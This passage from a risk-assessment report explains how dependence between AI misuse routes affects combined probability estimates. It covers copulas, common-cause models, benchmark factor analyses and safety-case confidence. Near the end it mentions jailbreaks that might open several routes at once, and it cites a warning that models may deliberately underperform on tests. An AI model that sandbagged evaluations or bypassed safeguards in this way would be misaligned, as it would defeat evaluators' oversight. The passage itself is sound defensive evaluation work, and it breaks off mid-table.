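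Correcting only part of such a model can make its estimate less accurate. Suppose the evaluator accounts for the shared skill within each step but still treats the two steps as independent. The estimate becomes 0.27², or 7.3%, which is further from the correct 19.2% than the original 13.0% was. Estimating the probability of the second step given that the first succeeded, as the product rule requires, would avoid this error and give 0.27 × 0.71, or 19.2%.

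### When success on one route makes another less likely

Dependence between routes can also be negative, and independence then understates an OR. One cause is competition for the actor's time, money or attention. Suppose that an actor always concentrates on one of the three routes, each equally often. The favored route has a 50% chance of success and the two neglected ones have 5% each. Every route succeeds in 20% of attempts overall, but the chance that at least one does is

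1 − 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.549

compared with 48.8% under independence. Success on route A suggests that the actor concentrated on A, so it lowers B's chance to 8.75%.

The extreme case is the CHOICE gate, where picking one route rules out the rest. If the actor picks one of three routes at random and the chosen route works 60% of the time, each route succeeds in 20% of all attempts. No two routes can succeed in the same attempt, so the probabilities add up to 60%.

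This result is consistent with the earlier one, in which a CHOICE gate with three 20% routes gave only 20%, because the 20% figures measure different things. In the earlier example, 20% was the chance that a route works if the actor chooses it. Here, it is the share of all attempts in which the route works, including attempts where the actor chose another one. Competition for resources does not make an actor more dangerous. If tests measured each route with the actor's full effort, but a real actor has to divide that effort, the actual success rates will be lower and the noisy-OR result may be too high.

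Actors with more resources may do better on every route, which makes the routes positively dependent across the whole population. Competition between routes for one actor's budget has the opposite effect, so the overall dependence could be positive or negative, depending on which effect is stronger.

Routes with different strengths can also be negatively dependent. Suppose that half of all targets have one kind of defense and half have another. Route A works on 35% of the first kind and 5% of the second, while route B works on 5% of the first and 35% of the second. Each works on 20% of targets overall, but at least one works on 38.25%, slightly more than the 36% that the formula gives. This is the reverse of the shared-skill case, because targets that are easier for one route are harder for the other. *Robust interpolation inequalities via Chebyshev-type integral inequalities* (2026) states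 the general rule that Chebyshev's inequality reverses when one function increases as the other decreases.

Software engineers have tried to create this kind of dependence on purpose. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different development methods, and *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* reports that this diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely. According to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), in these models a deliberately diverse system can be more reliable than one whose versions fail independently. An evaluator should not assume that dependence always makes the noisy-OR result too high, especially when an actor has chosen routes that cover one another's weaknesses.

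### Multiplying confidence in a safety case

The same mistake can occur in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A typical safety case depends on several claims that must all be true, so it combines them with AND. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculate how confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in each claim.

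Their example is a small part of an argument about cyber misuse. Its conclusion is that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five more days, and shutting down the system within one more. These claims and the reasoning that connects them to the evidence and the conclusion make up seven components.

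If the seven components are independent, the confidence that all of them hold is the product of the confidences in each. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect that level of confidence to be very difficult to achieve in practice, even for such a small part of the full argument.

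But the claims are probably not independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget, team and research findings may support detection, updating and shutdown. If one claim is true because the team is competent and well funded, the others are more likely to be true. Multiplying their probabilities therefore understates the confidence that all of them are true, as it does for any AND whose parts depend on a shared skill. Seven independent claims at 95% each would give 70%, while seven that were always true or false together would give 95%.

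Barrett and colleagues also use a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about the components and subtracts the total from 1. Seven components at 95% have a total doubt of 35%, which gives 65%. This is a valid lower bound whatever the dependence between the components, although they describe the method as relying on independence too. The bound is exact when no two components can be false at the same time, which is a form of negative dependence.

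They mention Bayesian networks with noisy-OR gates as a way to represent more complex relationships between claims. The network also has to represent whatever the claims have in common, such as the shared team, because changing the gate does not remove the independence assumption.

The error is more dangerous when a safety argument relies on redundancy. If any one of several safeguards could prevent harm, harm occurs only when all of them fail, and a shared weakness makes this more likely than independence implies. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they always coincide, so that nine of the safeguards add nothing.

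Dung and Mai also examined seven techniques for keeping AI systems safe and seven conditions under which those techniques might fail. One condition is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because some techniques may work only up to a certain level of capability. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, and argue that developers should often prefer techniques whose weaknesses differ, even if each one fails more often on its own.

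Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time and the developer can add one of two others. The first fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing safeguard also fails. The second fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one. Both safeguards fail in 5% of cases if the developer adds the first, but in only 2% if the developer adds the second, even though the second is less reliable on its own.

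## How far AI capabilities rest on shared skills

Most of the evidence on shared skills comes from benchmark scores. A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. These results describe how models differ from one another, but an evaluator needs to know whether one actor, using one model, would tend to succeed or fail on several routes together.

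### How researchers measure a common factor

Researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They use factor analysis or the related principal component analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences between models. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variance as possible. If its share is 75%, one number per model accounts for three quarters of the variance in the scores.

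The share depends on how many tests there are and how strongly they correlate. If every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.73, this share is 75%. Even k unrelated tests give a share of 1/k, so a share of 25% in a study of four tests would not be evidence of a shared skill.

### Scores that rise together

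In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied a method from research on human intelligence to language models. They narrowed 3,862 publicly listed models to 591 distinct ones and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on every other. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. They had expected four separate groups of abilities, but found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. They caution that their tests were fairly similar, which may have made the general factor look stronger.

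In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that three components explained about 97% of the variance in standard benchmark scores. The first was general capability, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

Neither study tested dangerous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) came closer by comparing models' general capability scores, calculated from 12 ordinary benchmarks, with their accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The rank correlations were 0.88, 0.81 and 0.86. (The paper reports them as negative numbers because it counts hazardous knowledge as a lower safety score.) So in 2024, models that scored higher on each hazardous subject tended to be more capable in general. But these were tests of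 knowledge, and in the laboratory trial described earlier, access to AI did not significantly help people complete practical work.

More recent studies find a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind ten widely used benchmarks and concludes that many of them measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 19 models with complete results on five tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Because most models had no score on most benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the shares from smaller groups with complete results.

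| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, most models | 42 | 4 | 90% |
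| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, more tests | 11 | 7 | 78% |

The figures are not strictly comparable because the studies used different tests and methods. Secondary sources can also misreport them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos quote the share in Ilić and Gignac's study as 85%, but the study gives 65.6%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled scores from 133 benchmarks, including CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. When they filled in the missing scores statistically, all 133 benchmarks contributed to the first factor in the same direction. When they used only reported scores, 131 correlated positively with that factor. They also predicted scores they had hidden, with a median error of 4.6 points.

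### Release dates and uneven profiles

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose an older generation averages 20% on each of two tests and a newer one averages 60%. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across both generations, the tests correlate at 0.8, only because newer models are better at both.

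Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate more strongly. Krakauer tried to correct for this effect by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain some of the pattern but not most of it.

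Models also have strengths that a single factor doesn't capture. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component captured only about half of the variance. A second component separated models good at agentic tasks, which involve many steps with tools, from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. The second component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding.

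Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second factor that reflects specialization more than strength. Long-context and coding tests are at one end, and web search, competition mathematics and the cyber test CyberGym are at the other. Two systems with the same general score could therefore differ on CyberGym.

Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge. After removing the first component from the five main tests, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations and interpreted them as specialization hidden beneath the general factor. But removing the component itself tends to make correlations negative. If five tests contribute equally to it, the average correlation afterward must be about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of separate skills. Hard science questions still correlated with hard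 mathematics (0.59), and simple word problems with coding (0.53). The first component's share was also lower among the newest models, at 64%, but that group had only four models.

The number of factors researchers find depends partly on which tests they choose. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at only 0.43 and 0.51. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this result with Ilić and Gignac's single factor. It argues that such conflicts arise because the tests don't meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as covering most of the relevant abilities. For example, tests that a model takes by itself cannot cover hands-on laboratory work.

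It is also unclear why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for forecasting, because in the deep world a developer who set out only to improve coding would also make every misuse route more likely to work. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world.

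### Correlation across models and dependence within one

None of these studies shows that routes are dependent for a particular model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale and uses those two numbers to predict the model's score. Scores on different tests rise and fall together across models because some models are more capable than others. A single model's capability is fixed, so it cannot make two routes succeed on the same attempts.

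Suppose that five models complete route A on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of attempts, and that each has the same success rate on route B. The two rates correlate perfectly across models, so a single factor explains all of the variance. But suppose also that each model's failures on A are independent of its failures on B. An evaluator who has measured the second model's 20% success rate on both routes can then use the noisy-OR, which correctly gives a 36% chance that the model completes at least one route when it attempts each once.

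Even if the evaluator did not know which of the five models the actor had, the two routes would be only weakly dependent. Both would succeed in 11% of attempts, compared with 9% under independence, and success on A would raise B's chance of success from 30% to 37%.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose that four other models have success rates on A and B of 20% and 20%, 20% and 40%, 40% and 20%, and 40% and 40%. These rates are uncorrelated across models. However, neither route ever works unless the actor has a certain kind of practical know-how, which only 40% of actors have. When they use the first of these models, actors with the know-how succeed on each route half the time, independently. The chance that at least one route works is

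0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30

The table compares the two models with a 20% success rate on both routes. The last row adds a route C with the same properties as the other two routes.

| | First group of models | Second group of models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between A and B across models | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that B works, given that A does | 20% | 50% |
| At least one of two routes works | 36% | 30% |
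| At least one of three routes works | 48.8% | 35% |

A factor analysis would find a perfect common factor in the first group, where the noisy-OR is correct, and no common factor in the second, where the noisy-OR overstates the risk.

A system's success rates, if measured accurately, already reflect its general ability, so it would be a mistake to adjust the estimate again because benchmarks correlate at 0.73 across models. When a result is missing, an evaluator can use the correlation to predict it from the system's other scores. But if the evaluator predicts several missing results from the same estimate of general ability, an error in that estimate could affect them all.

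### What still links the routes

Four main sources of dependence remain after testing.

The first is ability that the tests did not reveal. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* explains that the highest level of danger testers detect is only a lower bound on what a system can do. The paper measures danger on a single scale and gives each level a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect it. If the sensitivity is a constant r, the chance that the result falls at least d units short of the truth is e^(−r × d). The chance of falling at least two units short is therefore 14% if r is 1 per unit and 37% if r is 0.5. If danger does lie on one scale, such a shortfall would make every route's estimate too low.

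Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write that better tools, more computing time per task and specialized training, among other things, could increase a system's help to real users. They also warn that models may deliberately underperform on tests. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that actors find a better setup, which would raise all three routes from 20% to 40%. The combined probability is then 56.2%. Treating the routes as independent, each at the average of 25%, would give 57.8%. Using the original test results would give only 48.8%, so ignoring the dependence causes a much smaller error here than ignoring the possible better setup.

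Another source of dependence is doubt about whether test results carry over to real attempts. Researchers cannot ethically test people on harmful tasks, so they use safe substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a substitute should first be shown to predict performance on similar tasks, and suggest a minimum R² of 0.25. R² is the share of variation that a prediction explains, so a substitute could pass while leaving three quarters of the variation unexplained. If the estimates for every route rely on the same kind of substitute, they may all be wrong together. Suppose each of three routes works 40% of the time in tests, and it is equally likely that all three rates carry over fully or that none of the routes works in real attempts. Each route then has a 20% chance of working. A model that assumes the routes are independent would put the chance that at least one works at 48.8%, but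 the correct figure is 39.2%.

The actor's know-how can also link the routes, as in the second group of models, because someone who understands the field may notice mistakes in the system's advice whichever route they try. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone, the AI system working alone, and people working with the system. If the system alone does as well as people using it, they may only be passing on its output, and differences in their know-how probably contribute little to the dependence. Specifying the actor narrowly matters more when the result depends more on the person.

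Finally, the same safeguards or defenses may apply to every route. A developer who bans an actor's account closes all the routes that need the system, while a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, might open several at once. If only 40% of actors could get past the safeguards, the effect would be the same as in the earlier know-how example. Capability scores are a poor guide to this dependence. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had weak to moderate negative correlations with general capability, between −0.28 and −0.43. Evaluators therefore need to test safeguards separately and check whether a jailbreak that works for one route also works for the others.

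### Questions for finding shared skills

An evaluator can start by identifying the sub-tasks that recur across routes. Describing every route in the same terms makes them easier to find. Murray and colleagues do this in their cyber models by taking tactics and techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK framework. Two routes that contain the same tactic may depend on the same skill, even if they differ in every other way.

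A sub-task shared by several routes creates little dependence between them if it almost always succeeds. In the earlier example, two routes with a 20% chance each shared a first step that worked half the time, which lowered the combined probability from 36% to 32%. If the step worked 95% of the time and each route still had a 20% chance, the combined probability would be 35.8%. Dependence is therefore strongest when the shared sub-tasks are difficult. AI assistance can change which sub-tasks are difficult, because it helps with some more than others. In Murray and colleagues' models, three of the 14 tactics gained more from AI than the rest.

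Evaluators need to read the records of individual attempts to learn whether failures on different tests have the same cause, because total scores don't show this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly note that even when their method can predict a score, running the test can still show where a model fails. If a system fails on route A because it loses track of long tasks and on route B because it lacks a specific fact, the failures probably have separate causes. If it loses track on both, the evaluator can give it a better way to keep notes and run the tests again. A rise in both success rates would suggest that both routes depend on keeping track of long tasks.

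The shared cause also has to vary to make the two routes dependent. A weakness that affects every attempt equally lowers the success rate on both routes but doesn't make them succeed or fail together. It creates dependence if it appears on only some attempts, if some actors can make up for it and others can't, or if the evaluator is unsure whether it would persist outside the test.

A trial with human participants can measure some of this dependence directly, but only if the same people attempt safe versions of more than one route. Suppose 20 of 100 participants succeed on route A and 20 on route B. If the routes were independent, about four people would succeed on both. If 13 do, participants who succeed on one route are much more likely to succeed on the other.

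Such a trial would not reveal a problem that affects all participants equally, such as a weak test setup or an unrealistic task. To find these, the evaluator can ask:

- Do the estimates for several routes come from the same benchmark, substitute task or group of experts?
- Could one change, such as better tools or more computing time, raise the success rate on every route?
- Would a single refusal, account ban or jailbreak change the actor's chances on more than one route?
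- Could the same defense at the target stop several routes, and do some targets lack it?

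## Correcting the estimate for shared skills

An evaluator who suspects that routes share a skill knows that the noisy-OR result is probably too high, but not by how much. Several methods can correct it. The simplest uses only the routes' own probabilities and gives a range. The others give a single figure, but the evaluator must also estimate how the routes depend on one another.

### Bounds that need no extra information

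At least one route works at least as often as the best single route does, and no more often than the sum of all the probabilities:

largest p_i ≤ P(harm) ≤ the smaller of 1 and p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n

For three 20% routes, the combined probability is therefore between 20% and 60%. It is 20% if the routes always work on the same attempts and 60% if no two routes ever work on the same attempt. A leak counts as one more route, so with a 5% leak the range becomes 20% to 65%, and the uplift is between 15 and 60 percentage points.

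How useful the range is depends on the routes:

| Routes | Lower bound | Noisy-OR | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 1% | 1% | 2.97% | 3% |
| Three at 20% | 20% | 48.8% | 60% |
| One each at 60%, 20% and 10% | 60% | 71.2% | 90% |
| Ten at 20% | 20% | 89.3% | 100% |

When one route is much stronger than the rest, even the lower bound is close to the noisy-OR result. With ten equal routes, the bounds are so wide that they rule out almost no values.

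If the routes are linked only by a skill that never makes any of them less likely to work, the upper bound falls to the noisy-OR result. For three routes that each have a 20% chance of working, the range is then 20% to 48.8%. If the routes might also be negatively dependent, the upper bound is still 60%.

This range is enough for some decisions. The three-route system exceeds a developer's limit of 15% on the combined probability and stays under a limit of 65%, however the routes depend on each other. A limit of 40% is inside the range, so the developer needs to know more about how the routes are related.

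Results for pairs of routes narrow the range considerably. Suppose that separate groups of trial participants attempt safe versions of A and B, A and C, and B and C, and that 13% of each group succeed on both routes, as in the shared-skill example. At least one of A and B then works in 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.13, or 27%, of attempts. Route C might add nothing to this. At most it adds the 7% of attempts in which C works and A does not. The combined probability is therefore between 27% and 34%, and its exact value depends only on how often all three routes work:

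P(harm) = 0.6 − 3 × 0.13 + P(all three work)

If the same people attempt all three routes, the evaluator can simply count those who succeed at least once and needs no formula.

### Adding a common cause

Nuclear engineers have to estimate how often several backup components fail together. Two very reliable pumps may both fail because the same technician serviced them wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a concurrent failure of two or more components through a shared cause and a mechanism that couples them.

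The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for shared causes of failure. It splits each component's probability of failure into a private part and a shared part, and assumes that the shared event disables every component in the group. The shared fraction is called β. If three pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%, the shared event has a probability of 0.1%. All three pumps then fail together about once in a thousand cases, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

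For misuse, the shared event has to be one that makes every route succeed, such as the actor turning out to be an expert who could complete any of them. Let c be the probability of this event and q the private probability that a route works without it. A route fails only if the shared event does not occur and the private part fails too, so with 20% routes and c = 0.15,

0.85 × (1 − q) = 0.8

q = 1 − 0.8 / 0.85 = 0.059

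The combined probability is

1 − 0.85 × (0.8 / 0.85)³ = 0.291

The standard beta-factor calculation subtracts the shared part from the total, which would give q = 0.05. This is accurate enough for rare failures, but here it would lower each route's total probability from 20% to 19.25%, because it doesn't account for the attempts in which a route would have worked for both reasons.

The result moves from the noisy-OR figure to the lower bound as c increases:

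| Probability of the shared event | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48.8% |
| 5% | 43.3% |
| 10% | 36.8% |
| 15% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 20.0% |

To estimate c, the evaluator can ask an expert how likely route B is to work if the actor has already failed on route A. In this model, A's failure means that the shared event did not occur, so the expert's answer is q. In the shared-skill example, the answer would be 8.75%, which makes c equal to 1 − 0.8 / 0.9125, or 12.3%, and the combined probability 33.4%. This is slightly higher than the correct figure of 31.25% because the model's shared event guarantees success on every route, whereas the skill only raises each route's chance to 80%. The model therefore puts the chance that all three routes work at 12.4% instead of 10.25%.

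### What nuclear data can and cannot supply

More flexible models allow a common cause to affect only part of a group. Risk assessments of commercial nuclear plants mostly use two of these, the alpha-factor and Multiple Greek Letter models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each alpha factor is the share of failure events in which a specific number of components fail, such as exactly one or exactly two.

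The same idea works for routes. In the shared-skill example, 40.8% of successful attempts succeed on exactly one route, 26.4% on two and 32.8% on all three, for an average of 1.92 routes. The combined probability follows directly:

P(harm) = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / average number of routes that work in a successful attempt

This gives 0.6 / 1.92, or 31.25%. If the routes were independent, the average would be 1.23 and the result 48.8%. An evaluator could measure the average on safe tasks and combine it with separate estimates of the real routes' probabilities. This works only if success clusters in the same way on the real routes, which it may not if they are harder.

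Nuclear analysts take their alpha factors from a database of failures that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Even this industry is running short of data. Ma and colleagues' table lists 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020, and the whole group failed completely in only two of those 13. The factors also vary widely between components. Before analysts add the data for a particular component, their starting estimates are two to three times the general ones for strainers and 40% to 70% lower for pumps.

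An evaluator therefore has no good reason to borrow a value of β or c from nuclear power, and AI misuse has no comparable incident record from which to estimate one. Shorthill and colleagues, who work on a similar problem in digital control systems, observe that most common-cause models rely on operational data. They stress identifying the software attributes that could make redundant components fail together. An evaluator of misuse can likewise look for sub-tasks, tools and defenses that the routes share, then ask experts how much each one makes the routes succeed or fail together.

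The evaluator must also decide which routes to group together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a common-cause group as components that have a high potential to fail together and are usually similar in features such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. If only routes A and B share the 15% event and C is independent of both, the combined probability is 39.8%, compared with 29.1% when all three share it.

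Overestimating a common cause has opposite effects in nuclear safety and AI misuse estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that uncertainty about common-cause groups can lead to overestimates of common-cause failure. This makes a plant with backup pumps look more dangerous than it is, because the accident requires all of them to fail, but it makes an AI system with alternative misuse routes look safer than it is, because one success is enough. Assuming more dependence is therefore cautious for a nuclear analyst but not for an evaluator combining routes with an OR, who should assume less.

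### Modeling the skill explicitly

If the evaluator can name the shared skill, it can go into the model as a node of its own. The evaluator applies the noisy-OR at each level of the skill and then averages the results:

P(harm) = the sum, over all levels g, of P(G = g) × [1 − (1 − p_0(g)) × (1 − p_1(g)) × … × (1 − p_n(g))]

Here p_i(g) is the probability that route i is sufficient for an actor at skill level g, and p_0(g) is the leak at that level. In the shared-skill example, this calculation gave 31.25%. If the model also contains necessary steps, the averaging over skill levels has to come after all the gates have been combined, because correcting one gate at a time can make the estimate worse.

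The evaluator has to obtain:

- a definition of each skill level, precise enough for experts to agree on which level a given person has
- the share of attempts made by actors at each level
- each route's sufficiency probability at each level
- the leak at each level

With two levels and three routes, this requires nine numbers, compared with four for the basic noisy-OR. With ten routes, it requires 23 instead of 11.

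Test results can replace some of the experts' estimates. If a route works on 20% of attempts overall, and if 20% of attempts involve the skill and succeed 80% of the time, the success rate without the skill has to be

(0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.05

The same calculation can show that the inputs are inconsistent. If an expert thinks that 30% of attempts involve the skill and that 80% of those succeed, as before, those attempts alone would give the route a 24% success rate. The success rate without the skill would then have to be negative, so either the test result or one of the expert's figures is wrong.

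The leak may vary with skill too. If the chance of success without AI is 17% for actors with the skill and 2% for the rest, or 5% on average, the total probability of harm is 32.6% and the uplift is 27.6 percentage points. Using a 5% leak for everyone would raise the estimated uplift to 29.7 points, and also treating the routes as independent would raise it to 46.4. The uplift is lower when the leak varies because skilled actors account for most of the successes without AI and are also the people for whom an AI-assisted route is most likely to work, so more of the harm would have happened anyway.

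A skill node captures only the dependence the evaluator builds into it, and actors within one level may still differ. Suppose a quarter of the actors without the skill have a 20% chance of success on each route and the rest have no chance. The group's average is still 5% per route, but its chance of succeeding on at least one route falls from 14.3% to 12.2%, and the overall figure falls from 31.25% to 29.6%. In this example, the two-level node already accounted for most of the correction.

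Other shared causes, such as a jailbreak that works on every route, need their own nodes. With two causes at two levels each, the evaluator needs a probability for every route in each of four combinations. Nuclear analysts have also had to weigh detail against the available data. In a feasibility study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Idaho National Laboratory examined alternatives to the alpha-factor model, including a general dependency model. Ma and colleagues report that researchers have since estimated separate alpha factors for each type of cause, including design, environment and human error. But for now they prefer factors specific to each type of component, because the cause-specific ones mix data from dissimilar components and use categories that often do not match the problem the analyst is assessing. A skill node has the same weakness if experts cannot say who has the skill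 or how much it helps.

### Using a copula when the cause is unknown

When an evaluator has reason to think that routes are correlated but cannot identify an explicit cause, Murray and colleagues suggest in their methodology paper using a copula. A copula is a function that links several probabilities without changing any of them individually.

The one-factor Gaussian copula gives each route a hidden score made up of a shared part, Z, and a private part, ε_i:

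X_i = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × ε_i

Z and the ε_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Route i works if X_i exceeds a cutoff, which is set so that this happens with probability p_i. The parameter ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores of any two routes.

For a given value z of the shared part, route i works with probability

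p_i(z) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p_i) + √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ)]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The routes are independent once z is fixed, so the noisy-OR applies at each value:

P(harm) = 1 − the average, over all values of z, of (1 − p_1(z)) × … × (1 − p_n(z))

This has the same structure as a skill node, but with a continuous scale of unnamed skill instead of a few defined levels. The average has no simple formula, so a computer has to calculate it. Three 20% routes give these results:

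| ρ | B works, given that A does | At least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 48.8% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 44.0% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 38.9% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 32.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 20.0% |

Experts are unlikely to have a useful intuition about ρ, so it is better to ask them how likely route B is to work if route A does, and then find the ρ that matches their answer. In the shared-skill example the answer is 65%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.8 and a combined probability of 31.2%. This is almost exactly the correct probability, even though the copula assumes that skill varies continuously and the example has only two skill levels.

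Other correlations cannot replace ρ. In this example, the correlation between success on A and success on B, each scored as 1 or 0, is only 0.56. Correlations between benchmark scores are also unsuitable, because they are measured across AI models rather than across attempts.

Estimating ρ from data takes a large sample. If 13 of 100 trial participants succeed on both A and B, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 21%. Even if the evaluator knows that each route works exactly 20% of the time, a rate at the bottom of that interval implies a ρ of about 0.35 and a combined probability of 42%. A rate of 20%, near the top of the interval, implies that the two routes always work together and that the combined probability is 20%. The trial would clearly show that the routes are dependent but would leave the size of the correction very uncertain.

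Using a single ρ also means assuming that every pair of routes is equally correlated. The evaluator can relax this assumption by giving each route its own weight on Z, which requires ten more numbers for ten routes. A separate correlation for every pair would require 45.

The table below applies each method to the shared-skill example, where the correct answer is 31.25%. It also lists the extra inputs each method needs for three routes, assuming the evaluator already knows each route's individual probability and there is no leak.

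| Method | Extra inputs | Estimate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | None | 20–60% | Often too wide to settle a decision |
| Bounds with results for pairs | 3 | 27–34% | Needs people to attempt two routes each |
| Common-cause term | 1 | 33.4% | Ignores causes that help only some routes or help only partly |
| Skill node with two levels | 4 | 31.25% | Misses every shared cause it does not name |
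| Copula with a single ρ | 1 | 31.2% | Does not identify what the routes share |

### How SaferAI's models treat dependence

Murray and colleagues describe most of these tools but use few of them in their cyber models. Their methodology paper gives the formula for an "OR gate (or noisy OR gate)", sets the leak to zero for simplicity, and assumes that alternative paths succeed independently. The exception is when paths share a step, in which case the modeler should calculate that step's probability directly instead of combining the totals for each path. Murray and colleagues also left copulas and a node for the attacker's skill out of the cyber models, again for simplicity.

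The cyber models account for some dependence by conditioning each estimate on a benchmark score. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues argue that this helps capture dependence across steps, because the AI system's capability explains part of the correlation. Whether this is enough depends on what the steps or routes share.

Suppose the AI system in the example has a 20% chance of having the shared skill, and a benchmark shows whether it does. The evaluator can then use the 80% success rates if the system has the skill and the 5% rates if it doesn't, and the noisy-OR correctly gives 99.2% or 14.3%. But if it is the actors who differ in whether they have the skill, the benchmark score is the same for all of them. Each route still works 20% of the time at that score, so the noisy-OR result is still too high. Conditioning on a benchmark therefore accounts for differences between AI systems,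 but not between actors or targets.

Each factor in the cyber models also depends on only one benchmark, either Cybench or BountyBench. This makes no difference if the evaluator enters known scores for both. But if the scores are uncertain and no arrow in the network links them, a strong result on one benchmark won't raise the estimated probability of a strong result on the other. Murray and colleagues suggest that future models could use latent factors, unobserved quantities such as general skill, to connect several benchmarks to one estimate. A latent factor that fed several routes would also act as a shared-skill node.

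For necessary steps, the models allow for more dependence, since experts estimate each step's chance of success given success at the previous one. But the question should make clear that every earlier step has succeeded. Suppose A, B and C are necessary steps with the same probabilities as in the shared-skill example. If A succeeds, B's chance is 65%. If both succeed, C's chance is 79%, because two successes are stronger evidence of skill than one. An expert who considers only B's success would put C's chance at 65%, and the estimate for the whole attack would be 8.5% instead of 10.25%.

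Drawing all the inputs from one expert at a time keeps each expert's optimism or pessimism consistent across routes, but the effect on the average can be small. In the earlier example, one expert gave 10% for each route and the other gave 30%. The average of their combined probabilities is 46.4%, only 2.4 percentage points below the result of averaging their inputs first. This method also can't reveal a shared skill that both experts left out of their reasoning.

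Murray and colleagues list independence among the limitations of their methodology. They explain that, for computational reasons, they did not build a network in which every node depends on all the others, and they suggest that future research estimate more of the relationships between factors. Experts would have to judge each added relationship. A copula with a badly estimated ρ might not improve the estimate, but leaving the copula out also assumes a value for ρ, which is zero.

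### How the correction changes the value of safeguards

Dependence affects both the total risk and which safeguards are worth having. In the next table, one developer assumes the routes are independent and another models the shared skill. Both know how each safeguard would affect the individual routes.

| Safeguard | Combined probability, assuming independence | Combined probability with the shared skill |
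|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 31.25% |
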